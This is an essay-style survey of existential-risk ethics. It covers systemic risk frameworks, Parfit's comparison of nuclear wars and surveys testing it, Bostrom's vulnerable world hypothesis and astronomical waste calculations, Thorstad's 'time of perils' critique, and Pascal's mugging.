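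The table leaves out the third component because including it would split every scenario into many smaller ones. For example, a pandemic that begins because a country has neglected veterinary surveillance needs different policies from one that begins with a laboratory accident. The accident could involve an individual's lack of skill, an institution's bad incentives or weak international monitoring. So the table covers physical and technical pathways much better than political ones.

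Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, put more weight on what happens after the first shock. They distinguish vulnerability, a property of a system, from amplification, the process by which a hazard leads to damage much larger than its direct impact. They note that important infrastructure is clustered near centres of volcanic activity, which makes even lower-magnitude eruptions more dangerous, and that when governments restrict trade after a jump in food prices, prices usually rise further. In our case, countries might each ban grain exports to protect their own citizens, and the bans together could do more harm than the haze.

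In such a crisis, trade connections let a country with a bad harvest buy food elsewhere, but they also let a large failure spread. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a comparison with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each much less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once.

Their framework also includes latent risk, which present-day activities create but which becomes active only under certain future conditions, such as the aftermath of a catastrophe. Suppose governments in our case had been cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If the crisis stopped the spraying, temperatures would rebound quickly, just as farmers were recovering. A list of present hazards could easily miss this danger because it depends on another disaster happening first. The drawback of such a broad framework is that almost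 anything can be a contributing factor, and Arnscheidt and colleagues state that it is not a complete causal model.

### Neat risks and messy ones

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher in philosophy and public policy, distinguished risks mainly by the attention they get. Beard and Torres report her complaint that the field concentrates on what she calls "sexy" risks, which start suddenly, fit neatly into existing disciplines and, because technology drives them, support a flattering view of human ingenuity. "Unsexy" risks build up slowly, cross disciplinary boundaries and arise from ordinary behaviour, such as having children and earning a living. Her examples include soil erosion, overfishing, water scarcity, mass unemployment and overpopulation. "Unsexy" risks are highly likely to do serious damage short of an existential catastrophe.

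Kuhlemann's ethics explain part of the contrast. She thinks an existential catastrophe would be bad mainly because of the harm to the people living through it, so the difference between killing everyone and killing very many people matters much less to her than to Bostrom. Someone who cares most about the loss of future generations could accept her description of slow risks and still give them lower priority. Kuhlemann also campaigns on population issues, but readers can accept the rest of her argument without agreeing with her about overpopulation.

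Our eruption doesn't fit either of her types. It is sudden and has an obvious specialist, but technology doesn't cause it, and the hunger that follows is messy. Asteroid impacts, which she counts among the neat risks, aren't technological either, so her three features don't always go together. Her contrast is more useful for the years before the eruption. If farmers had already exhausted their soils and governments had let their reserves run down, a slow problem would have turned a survivable shock into a famine. But two separate lists of risks don't explain how a slow risk and a sudden one combine.

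### Does sorting by hazard assume a single killer?

Some of the founders' scenarios involve more than one cause, although critics of the cause-by-cause approach say it treats a catastrophe as the work of one hazard large enough to kill everyone. In 2002 Bostrom worried that the survivors of a nuclear war might live in stone-age conditions, where something else could kill them. His point about depleted coal and oil also involves more than one cause.

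Beard and Torres offer a more careful version of the objection. They say the approach works only if a disaster has one or a few causal pathways and researchers can model them simply enough to find solutions. These conditions are plausible for an asteroid strike, but much less so for a food crisis in which dozens of governments react to one another.

The assumption does the most harm when someone adds up the risks. Bostrom described a "direct" way of estimating humanity's chances, in which a researcher assigns a probability to each type of disaster and subtracts the total from one. Suppose our eruption has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in a given decade, and a war that closes the alternative sea routes independently has the same chance. The chance of both in the same decade is 1 in 100. If half of those coincidences led to a global catastrophe, the risk would be 1 in 200 per decade. A researcher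 who asked only whether each event could cause the catastrophe alone would enter zero for both. The total would be wrong unless the list had a separate entry for the combination or its entry for unforeseen disasters happened to cover it.

Ord partly answers this in *The Precipice* with "risk factors", which raise the total risk without necessarily being catastrophes of the relevant size themselves. His main example is war between great powers, which could make the use of nuclear or biological weapons more likely and weaken cooperation against other threats. One can measure a risk factor by how much the total risk would fall without it. In the example above, removing either the eruption or the war would remove the whole 1-in-200 risk, so each contributes 1 in 200. These contributions overlap, so one cannot add them up as if they were separate hazards.

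Someone who sorts risks by hazard can still use risk factors to recognise combinations. But risk factors don't explain how the combinations work, and Ord still organises his estimates around individual hazards. A researcher would need something like the systemic schemes to explain why a closed strait and a poor harvest are worse together than apart.

Defenders of sorting by cause can also argue that it is practical. Bostrom could recommend more money for programmes that map dangerous asteroids, and a public watchdog for hazardous physics experiments, because each risk had an identifiable source. It is harder to identify who should act on "global interconnectedness". Avin and colleagues accept that planning for food shortages doesn't rule out deflecting asteroids or dismantling nuclear weapons. The defence is weaker for volcanoes, because nobody knows how to stop a large eruption, and most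 of what people can do about one involves food, transport and preparation.

Systemic schemes have also produced few estimates. Avin and colleagues' table shows how many scenarios could damage a system by a given route, but they acknowledge that setting priorities would also require knowing probabilities, costs and how effective each measure would be. In 2014 Seth Baum and the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh proposed measuring the risk of crossing a damaging threshold in human systems. Beard and Torres, who are sympathetic to this kind of work, call the framework underdeveloped and only informally applied.

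The lack of estimates is a weakness for anyone who has to divide a budget, but it doesn't show that the pathways are unimportant. Even a precise figure for a hazard can fail to measure the relevant risk. Geological records can help establish how often volcanoes like the one in our example erupt, but the risk of a global famine also depends on how governments and traders would respond.

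## Thought experiments about extinction

People who agree that extinction would be a catastrophe may still disagree about how much worse it would be than a disaster with survivors. Philosophers try to settle this by comparing imagined disasters. In the best-known example, Parfit compares two nuclear wars. Bostrom later used an imagined urn to argue instead that a future invention might devastate civilisation.

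### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asks which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, which at the time would have killed nearly 5 billion people. He thought the difference between the 99% war and extinction was "very much greater", although extinction adds only about 50 million deaths.

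His reason is the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If all that possible history were a single day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. (The doomsday argument, if it is sound, makes so long a future unlikely.)

A long future matters only if it is worth having, and Parfit names two groups who would agree with him that it is, for different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would count the happiness of everyone who might have lived. The second group cares mainly about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would say that the highest achievements are still to come. Parfit's own example of a field where much is still to come was non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only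 since about 1960.

Parfit couldn't simply adopt the utilitarians' reason, because earlier in the book he had objected that classical utilitarianism implies the "Repugnant Conclusion", that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all live very well. He called the theory that would avoid this conclusion Theory X, and admitted that he hadn't found it. Some philosophers will reject the utilitarian reason altogether, because they think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist can't be worse off.

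Parfit's claim also needs a factual premise, that the survivors of the 99% war would probably recover. A small calculation shows how much depends on it. Let the lives of everyone now alive be worth 100 units and the whole of the future F units, and let p be the probability that the survivors recover and go on to have that future. Suppose, for simplicity, that peace would secure the future for certain. Then:

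Peace = 100 + F

The 99% war = 1 + pF

Extinction = 0

Going from peace to the 99% war loses 99 + (1 − p)F. Going from the 99% war to extinction loses 1 + pF. The loss from extinction is the larger of the two only if

(2p − 1)F > 98

If recovery is certain, the future only has to be worth about as much as the lives of the people alive now. If recovery has a 90% chance, F has to exceed 122.5 units, which is still modest. But if the chance is 50% or less, the inequality never holds, however long the future might be, because the 99% war has already destroyed at least half of the future's expected value. So someone can share all of Parfit's values and still reject his answer because they doubt that the remaining 1% could rebuild. Bostrom had such doubts himself in 2002. (If peace doesn't guarantee the future either, p only has to be more than half the chance humanity would have had under peace.)

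The calculation also assumes that the value of lives adds up. In *Replication Ethics* (2017), the physicist Adrian Kent notes that many people defend Parfit's answer by counting future lives, then asks what follows if technology could run the same conscious life many times. It isn't obvious that a thousand identical lives are worth a thousand times as much as one. This matters little for a future of ordinary, varied people, but more for estimates that include large numbers of digital minds.

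The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) soon applied a similar premise to the debate about nuclear deterrence. He thought it implausible to oppose deterrence merely on the grounds that it was better to be "red than dead". His broader argument compared how nuclear war and Soviet domination would affect existing people everywhere and future generations. He mainly sought to defend the view that it matters enormously to ensure that future generations exist. Parfit's comparison alone doesn't determine how much a government should spend to slightly reduce the chance of extinction. Multiplying a huge value by a tiny probability leads to the problem of Pascal's mugging, in which a far-fetched promise of an enormous benefit seems to outweigh everything else.

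### How other people answer

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) reports a test of Parfit's comparison on members of the public. Schubert, Caviola and Faber replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" and "nuclear war" with "a catastrophe", and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which was greater, the difference between the first and second outcomes or the difference between the second and third.

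In the British sample, 213 of the 257 people who read the basic wording gave that ranking. Only 50 of the 213, or 23%, judged as Parfit did. The lower death toll should have led more people to his answer, because it makes recovery more plausible and means that the final step kills 20% of humanity rather than 1%. With his original figures, the share would probably have been even smaller.

Other participants read different versions. One reminded them to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. Another described a future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach unless it went extinct. The table shows what share of the participants who gave the expected ranking judged as Parfit did. The sample sizes cover all versions of the question.

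| Sample | Size | Basic wording | With the reminder | With a very good future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 1,251 | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| US public | 855 | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 196 | 37% | Not asked | 77% |
| People committed to reducing existential risk | 71 | 86% | Not asked | 95% |

Two further versions tested whether sympathy for the victims explained the usual answer. When the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, 44% of the British participants and 35% of the Americans thought extinction was the bigger step. When it made people sterile instead of killing them, the figures were 47% and 29%. The American result for sterilisation did not differ significantly from the result for the basic wording, so the evidence for that part of the explanation is weaker.

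Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term future unless something draws their attention to it. This is plausible, but the reminder may have worked in other ways. The words "the long-term consequences" were in bold, which some participants could have taken as a hint about the right answer. Participants also read that recovery was possible, which would have given those who had doubted it a good reason to change their minds.

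The version with a very good future is easier to interpret because it states that humanity recovers, which sets p in the calculation above to 1, and it makes F very large. Most people then agree with Parfit, so his disagreement with the public is partly about what would happen after a catastrophe and partly about values. About a quarter of the British participants who read this version still thought the first 80% of deaths made the bigger difference.

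Among people already committed to reducing existential risk, 24 of the 28 who answered the basic question agreed with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may motivate people to do the work. But they recruited these participants through an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups, so some may have learned the judgement from the movement. Either way, researchers in the field shouldn't assume that their own reaction to the case is widely shared.

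Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him and gave an argument meant to change their minds, so the low figure for the public doesn't refute him. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with him. That is some evidence that people would still give his answer after reflection, but it is only a correlation.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent surveys, which included 185 Americans and 143 Chinese participants. In the US sample, 69% thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, as did 70% of the Chinese sample. Most of the rest thought it would be neither good nor bad. The median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, though the two sets of answers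 didn't differ significantly. None of the main studies repeated Parfit's comparison, so they can't show whether people in China would answer it as the British and Americans did.

Survey answers suggest that few people treat extinction as in a class of its own. When asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, the median American said 30% and the median Chinese participant 40%. Someone who thought extinction was thousands of times worse than any other disaster would presumably give a much lower figure. In a separate experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half the participants the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. This reduced the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but made no significant difference to how people ranked extinction against healthcare, education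 and other public causes. Like the answers to Parfit's question, the stated thresholds depend a good deal on what people have just been thinking about.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than good policy.

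To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom changes one fact about the history of physics. In 1933 Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard might try to keep this secret, but other physicists would work it out. Governments might ban glass and batteries, but they could never collect them all, and sooner or later someone would start destroying cities.

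Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn of possible inventions contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global cooperation problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. By "devastation" he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. These thresholds are well short of an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis is easier to satisfy than one about extinction.

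He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How the damage happens | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the enemy can't answer | Global governance |
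| Type 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up | Warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance |
| Type 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger that careful people miss | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Greater caution, though this helps only if everyone is cautious |

Type 1 depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a germ that killed billions, a single success would be enough to devastate civilization.

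Bostrom considers several ways to protect a vulnerable world. Giving up new technology altogether would be unrealistic, and by his definition it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, but thinks this can't deal with every danger.

Changing people's motives wouldn't do much either. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one such person or many thousands to devastate the world. If the number needed could range over three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the supply of such people helps only when that number falls within a particular factor of two. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is roughly 10% of a range of three powers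 and 5% of a range of six.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that continuously uploads video and sound. Software looks for suspicious activity, and officers decide whether to intervene. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output. He thinks it might have to exist in advance, at least on standby, because a dangerous discovery could leave only hours or days to act.

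He acknowledges that either measure could help make a tyranny permanent, and does not say whether the benefits outweigh that danger. He claims that the possibility of a black ball is a reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis.

The story doesn't specify how many of the balls are black. Suppose people make 1,000 more inventions and each is a random draw. If one ball in a million is black, the chance of drawing at least one black ball is about 0.1%. If one in a thousand is black, the chance is about 63%, and if none are, it is zero. The urn is equally easy to imagine in all three cases. Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A better answer would require evidence about which weapons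 are physically possible, how hard they are to make and how many people would use them. On the last point, Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million might be undeterrably destructive, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide. He calls this plausible but doesn't cite a measurement.

Parfit specifies the outcomes of his wars and asks how bad they are, so he doesn't need to show that a nuclear war is likely. The urn, by contrast, supports a claim about the world that could be false even if everyone agrees that drawing a black ball would be terrible. The story of the easy bomb shows that a technology could be both simple and devastating, and that ordinary laws might not contain it. The story can help find gaps in present institutions, but it isn't evidence that such a technology exists.

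The image may nonetheless make the hypothesis seem more likely than the argument does. In an online discussion, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, one commenter objected that anyone who keeps drawing balls seems bound to pick a black one eventually, so disaster looks inevitable, but added that Bostrom doesn't say this. Bostrom also recognises that real inventors have clues about what they will discover, and suggests giving the balls different textures that partly reveal their colours. If people can feel for dangerous balls and leave them alone, continued invention need not end in disaster.

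### Can anyone judge such cases?

Philosophers disagree about how far to trust imagined cases. In a 1985 paper on their role in ethics, Jonathan Dancy argued that they are too thin to guide judgements about real situations. A closer look at a real situation may reveal a detail that changes what matters in it, but an imagined one has only the details its author supplied. Parfit's description of the 99% war doesn't mention where the survivors are, what they have left or whether they can rebuild. Readers have to fill these in, and the surveys suggest that their answers depend on how they do so. The easy bomb is described much more fully, but the urn has even less detail than Parfit's war, only the colours of the balls.

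Kathleen Wilkes was more concerned about cases too far from reality. In *Real People* (1988) she criticised thought experiments about personal identity, including Parfit's, in which people divide in two or travel by teletransporter. She argued that changing one fact about the world usually means changing many others, and unless the author explains which, readers can't tell what they are imagining. This objection largely doesn't apply to Parfit's wars, since both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals when he wrote.

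Wilkes's objection applies to the easy bomb. If a battery, some metal and two panes of glass could release nuclear energy, the laws of physics would have to be different, and it is hard to know what else would change with them. Bostrom notices a similar problem with his climate example. If the Earth's temperature had been that sensitive to carbon dioxide, the much higher levels of the distant past would probably have prevented complex life, including humans, from evolving. He proposes an alternative closer to the actual world, in which industry uses far more chlorofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that barely occur in nature. Wilkes's objection is weaker against his general point, because a dangerous virus wouldn't require new laws of physics.

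In a 2011 paper on how outlandish imaginary cases can be, Jakob Elster distinguished two easily confused objections to such cases. One is that moral principles are for guiding action in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant to them. This doesn't apply to Parfit's case, which is about our world, or to the urn, which isn't a test of a moral principle. The other is that we can't trust our intuitions about situations so unlike our own. Parfit's case is more vulnerable to this objection than it looks, because people can imagine a nuclear war but have no intuitive sense of a billion years. His comparison with a day makes the proportion vivid, but readers who are moved by it may not grasp the quantity any better.

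Experimental philosophers, who test philosophical intuitions with surveys, object that people's judgements are unstable. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that American students of East Asian and Western descent gave different answers to standard cases about knowledge, though later, larger studies mostly failed to find this difference. Evidence that irrelevant features can sway people's judgements has held up better. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order of moral scenarios affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. Philosophical training may therefore not protect Parfit's readers from such influences.

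But not every change of answer is a sign of unreliability. The order of two questions has no bearing on which outcome is worse, but whether humanity recovers and what its future is like are highly relevant. People who switch to Parfit's answer on learning these facts may be reasoning well. The reminder about long-term consequences is harder to classify because it gave people little information they couldn't have worked out themselves. If they agree with Parfit only when prompted, he can say they had overlooked something, while a critic can say the prompt led them to give one consideration too much weight. The surveys don't show which explanation is right.

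Timothy Williamson gives the main defence of the armchair method in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). He argues that we judge whether an imagined person knows something with the same abilities we use to judge what would have happened if a driver had braked sooner, not with a special faculty of intuition. These abilities can go wrong, but we can't reject them wholesale without giving up much of our ordinary knowledge. His main examples are about knowledge rather than the value of whole futures, but the defence can be extended to Parfit's thought experiment. People compare losses all the time, and they can recognise that a setback a community recovers from is different from one that ends it.

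The defence also supports part of Bostrom's story. Anyone who knows how much people differ can judge that if every household could make a nuclear bomb, somebody would use one. People learn to make such judgements by dealing with other people. But nobody has had similar practice at guessing which technologies physics and biology will allow, so ordinary judgement is a much poorer guide to whether the urn contains a black ball.

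## Expected-value arithmetic

Parfit's comparison implies that extinction would be far worse than a war with survivors, but it doesn't establish how much a small reduction in the chance of extinction is worth. Bostrom estimated this by multiplying the number of lives the future could hold by how much someone could reduce that chance. The products are so large that, if his premises are right, reducing existential risk outranks almost every other way of doing good.

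### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began by estimating how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion, and that with advanced nanotechnology the resources of one star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second. He put the processing power of a human brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second or less, and assumed that a computer doing the same work would have the same experiences. Then:

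10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

He estimated that the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling it forgoes about 10³⁸ lives, which he rounded to 10²⁹ a second. He also gave a lower estimate that doesn't depend on computers being conscious. With ten billion biological humans around each star, each second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion lives.

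This count becomes a moral argument only with further premises. The future lives have to be worth living, which Bostrom considers a modest assumption because most people think present lives usually are. Lives have to count equally regardless of when they occur. Their value also has to add up, so that another happy life is worth as much in a crowded universe as in an empty one. Total utilitarians accept all of this, and Bostrom points out that people who also value friendship, noble character or beauty can accept it too.

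He thinks his conclusion could still hold with some discounting of future lives, but the discount rate would have to be extremely small or shrink over time. At a constant 1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for less than one part in 10⁴³ of a life today. A century of 10³⁸ lives at that distance would count for less than one present life.

So far, the argument seems to favour settling space as fast as possible. Bostrom draws the opposite lesson, because humanity might fail to settle it at all. Suppose a settled supercluster would produce value at a steady rate of w a year for T years, and that humanity has a probability p of getting there. A delay of D years costs pDw. Raising the probability of success by one percentage point gains 0.01Tw. The two are equal when

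D = 0.01T ÷ p

If T is a billion years and p, the probability of success, is nearly 100%, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 10 million years. If p is 50%, it is worth a delay of 20 million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years.

The rate w cancels out, so this comparison doesn't depend on how many people each star could support. It depends on how long the future could last. The enormous population figures matter only when someone compares reducing existential risk with a different kind of good, such as treating malaria. (An encyclopedia-style entry on *astronomical waste* notes that later authors usually use the phrase for the loss from extinction, although Bostrom's subtitle refers to the cost of delay.)

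The last premise is that people can change the probability of settlement, and Bostrom states it only as a condition. He writes that if our actions have "even the slightest effect" on that probability, this will outweigh their effect on when settlement takes place. He doesn't name an action and estimate its effect. An action could also slightly increase the risk, which by the same argument would be as bad as an equal reduction would be good.

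### Maxipok

Bostrom's practical rule, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it in his 2002 paper, and again in 2013, as a rule of thumb, because people have other moral aims as well. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Since no action can rule out extinction, maximin would favour enjoying ourselves in the time we have left.

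Maxipok gives the same answer as expected value when all OK outcomes are about equally good, but it can give a different one when they aren't. Suppose one policy offers a 90% chance of a future worth 50 units, a second offers an 80% chance of a future worth 100, and failure is worth nothing under either. If both futures count as OK, maxipok ranks the first policy higher, although its expected value is 45 units and the second's is 80. Bostrom could answer that a future with only half the value it might have had isn't OK. That would avoid the conflict, but only by putting the judgement about value into the definition of an OK outcome.

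### The calculations of 2013

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom compares reducing existential risk with saving people alive today. His cautious calculation assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, which gives 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save 10⁸ lives in expectation. He says this is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, and the arithmetic is correct.

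The better-known calculation uses 10⁵⁴ years of life for simulated minds, or about 10⁵² lives of a century each. Bostrom gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct and considers a reduction in risk of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The product is:

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom says that the reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives, which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give an answer ten billion times larger. The mismatch may be a mistake, or he may have left a very wide margin.

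An error of that size would ruin most calculations, but it makes no practical difference here because both figures are far greater than a billion. Sandberg's defence of rough numbers applies, since the gap between the options is much wider than the error. But if such a large error doesn't change the result, the result depends very little on the exact inputs and mostly on the assumptions that the future will be vast if we survive the present danger, and that somebody can identify an action that lowers the risk by 10⁻²⁰ rather than raising it.

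### Thorstad's reply

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption about the future. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, accepts expected value and total utilitarianism for the sake of argument, and starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Let r be the risk of extinction in each century and v the value of a century that humanity survives. The future is then worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

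The whole future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% a century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

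fr × v/r = fv

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. When risk is high, the cut lowers the chance of extinction by more, but humanity is also likely to die out sooner afterwards, so surviving this century is worth less. For example, if r is 20%, a 10% cut brings this century's risk down to 18%. Survival is worth five centuries, so a reduction of two percentage points is worth a tenth of a century. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1.8% is worth the same amount, and even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

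In the model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, or a billion lives if a century contains ten billion. The model therefore supports spending heavily on measures that would achieve such a cut, but it gives much less support to tiny reductions. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its level would be worth about a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

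Thorstad tries several ways of making the future more valuable. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries, a 10% relative cut in a risk of 20% a century is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in every direction, the cut is worth 60.5 centuries. The figures are much larger when risk is low. With squared growth and a risk of 0.2% a century, the same relative cut is worth 49,950 centuries. So people who think that humanity is in great danger have less reason to expect reducing risk to have astronomical value, unless they also think that the danger will pass.

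Many of them do think so. According to what Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose that the danger lasts N centuries at risk r, and that risk is s a century from then on. A fractional cut f in this century's risk is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The term before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed one century. The rest comes from the better chance of reaching the safe period. With r at 20%, f at 10%, one dangerous century and a later risk of 0.01%, the formula gives 0.02v + 0.02 × 9,999v, or about 200 centuries. The table shows the value, in centuries, of the same 10% cut under other assumptions.

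| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no fall) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text at one point links the value of 160 centuries to a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and his own table show that it should be 0.01%.)

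In the column for one dangerous century, the value rises from 0.1 to 200, a factor of 2,000, only because the prediction about later risk changes. The moral premises and the action's effect on this century's risk stay the same. The prediction is an empirical claim, and multiplying by the size of the future can't support it, because the expected size of the future depends on it.

### Will the danger pass?

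Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser as its power grows. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how wisdom would reduce risk by the necessary factor of hundreds or thousands. For example, a more united world might lead governments to care about everyone's survival instead of only their own citizens'. The government of a country with 5% of the world's population would then care about only 20 times as many people. For India and China, which each have more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven.

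Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic argument, which Thorstad thinks is among the best. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a society that uses its resources well will move workers and research into safety. In his model, risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas people who think the risk is high mostly blame new technology. It also assumes resources go where they do the most good. In practice, each country has a reason to let the others pay for global safety.

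A third suggestion is that settlements on other planets would protect humanity. They would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would offer much protection from an engineered disease or a hostile machine intelligence. He sets aside the argument that advanced artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period, because it raises too many further questions for one paper. That is a substantial omission, since some people who expect the danger to pass would rely on this argument.

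### From lives to dollars

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applied similar reasoning to published estimates. He noted that Bostrom's cautious calculation assumes a billion-year future is available to anyone who survives. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below roughly two in a million, about a hundred thousand times lower than 20%. A seemingly tiny reduction in risk over the whole future could therefore require an enormous reduction in every century.

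He also reworked a 2017 estimate by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. On their most favourable figures, a $250 billion programme that cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% would save a year of life for about 12 cents. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on for a million years, which ignores every other way humanity might end. With a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to $50 per year of life. If the programme reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250. The best global health charities, such as those that distribute malaria nets, can save a year of life for about $100, less than half that amount.

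Thorstad calls these assumptions "mistakes", along with the failure to allow for a shrinking population. The multiplication is sound, but the assumptions about future risk and population are contestable, and anyone who expects the danger to pass can reasonably reject some of his corrections.

His doubts also don't show that the danger won't pass. Someone might give a 10% chance to the version with one dangerous century and a later risk of 0.01%, and think that otherwise the risk will stay at 20%. For that person, the 10% cut is worth 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 20 centuries, and nearly all of this comes from a possibility they consider unlikely. A much smaller chance of an even safer and more populous future could give the same result, because expected value has no cutoff below which a possibility is too improbable to matter.

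### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Bostrom himself raised this difficulty in a 2009 dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a much larger reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger claims magical powers and raises the offer. If Pascal gives the promise a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, an offer of a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life has an expected value of 1,000 days, which is worth more than his wallet. Whatever probability Pascal names, the mugger can promise enough to outweigh it, unless Pascal becomes correspondingly more sceptical as the promise grows.

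Philosophers call the general principle "fanaticism". Wilkinson (2020) defines it in *In defense of fanaticism* as the claim that any chance of a benefit, however tiny, is better than a modest guaranteed benefit if the uncertain benefit is large enough. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria with certainty or to fund research with a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that this conclusion goes against his own intuition.

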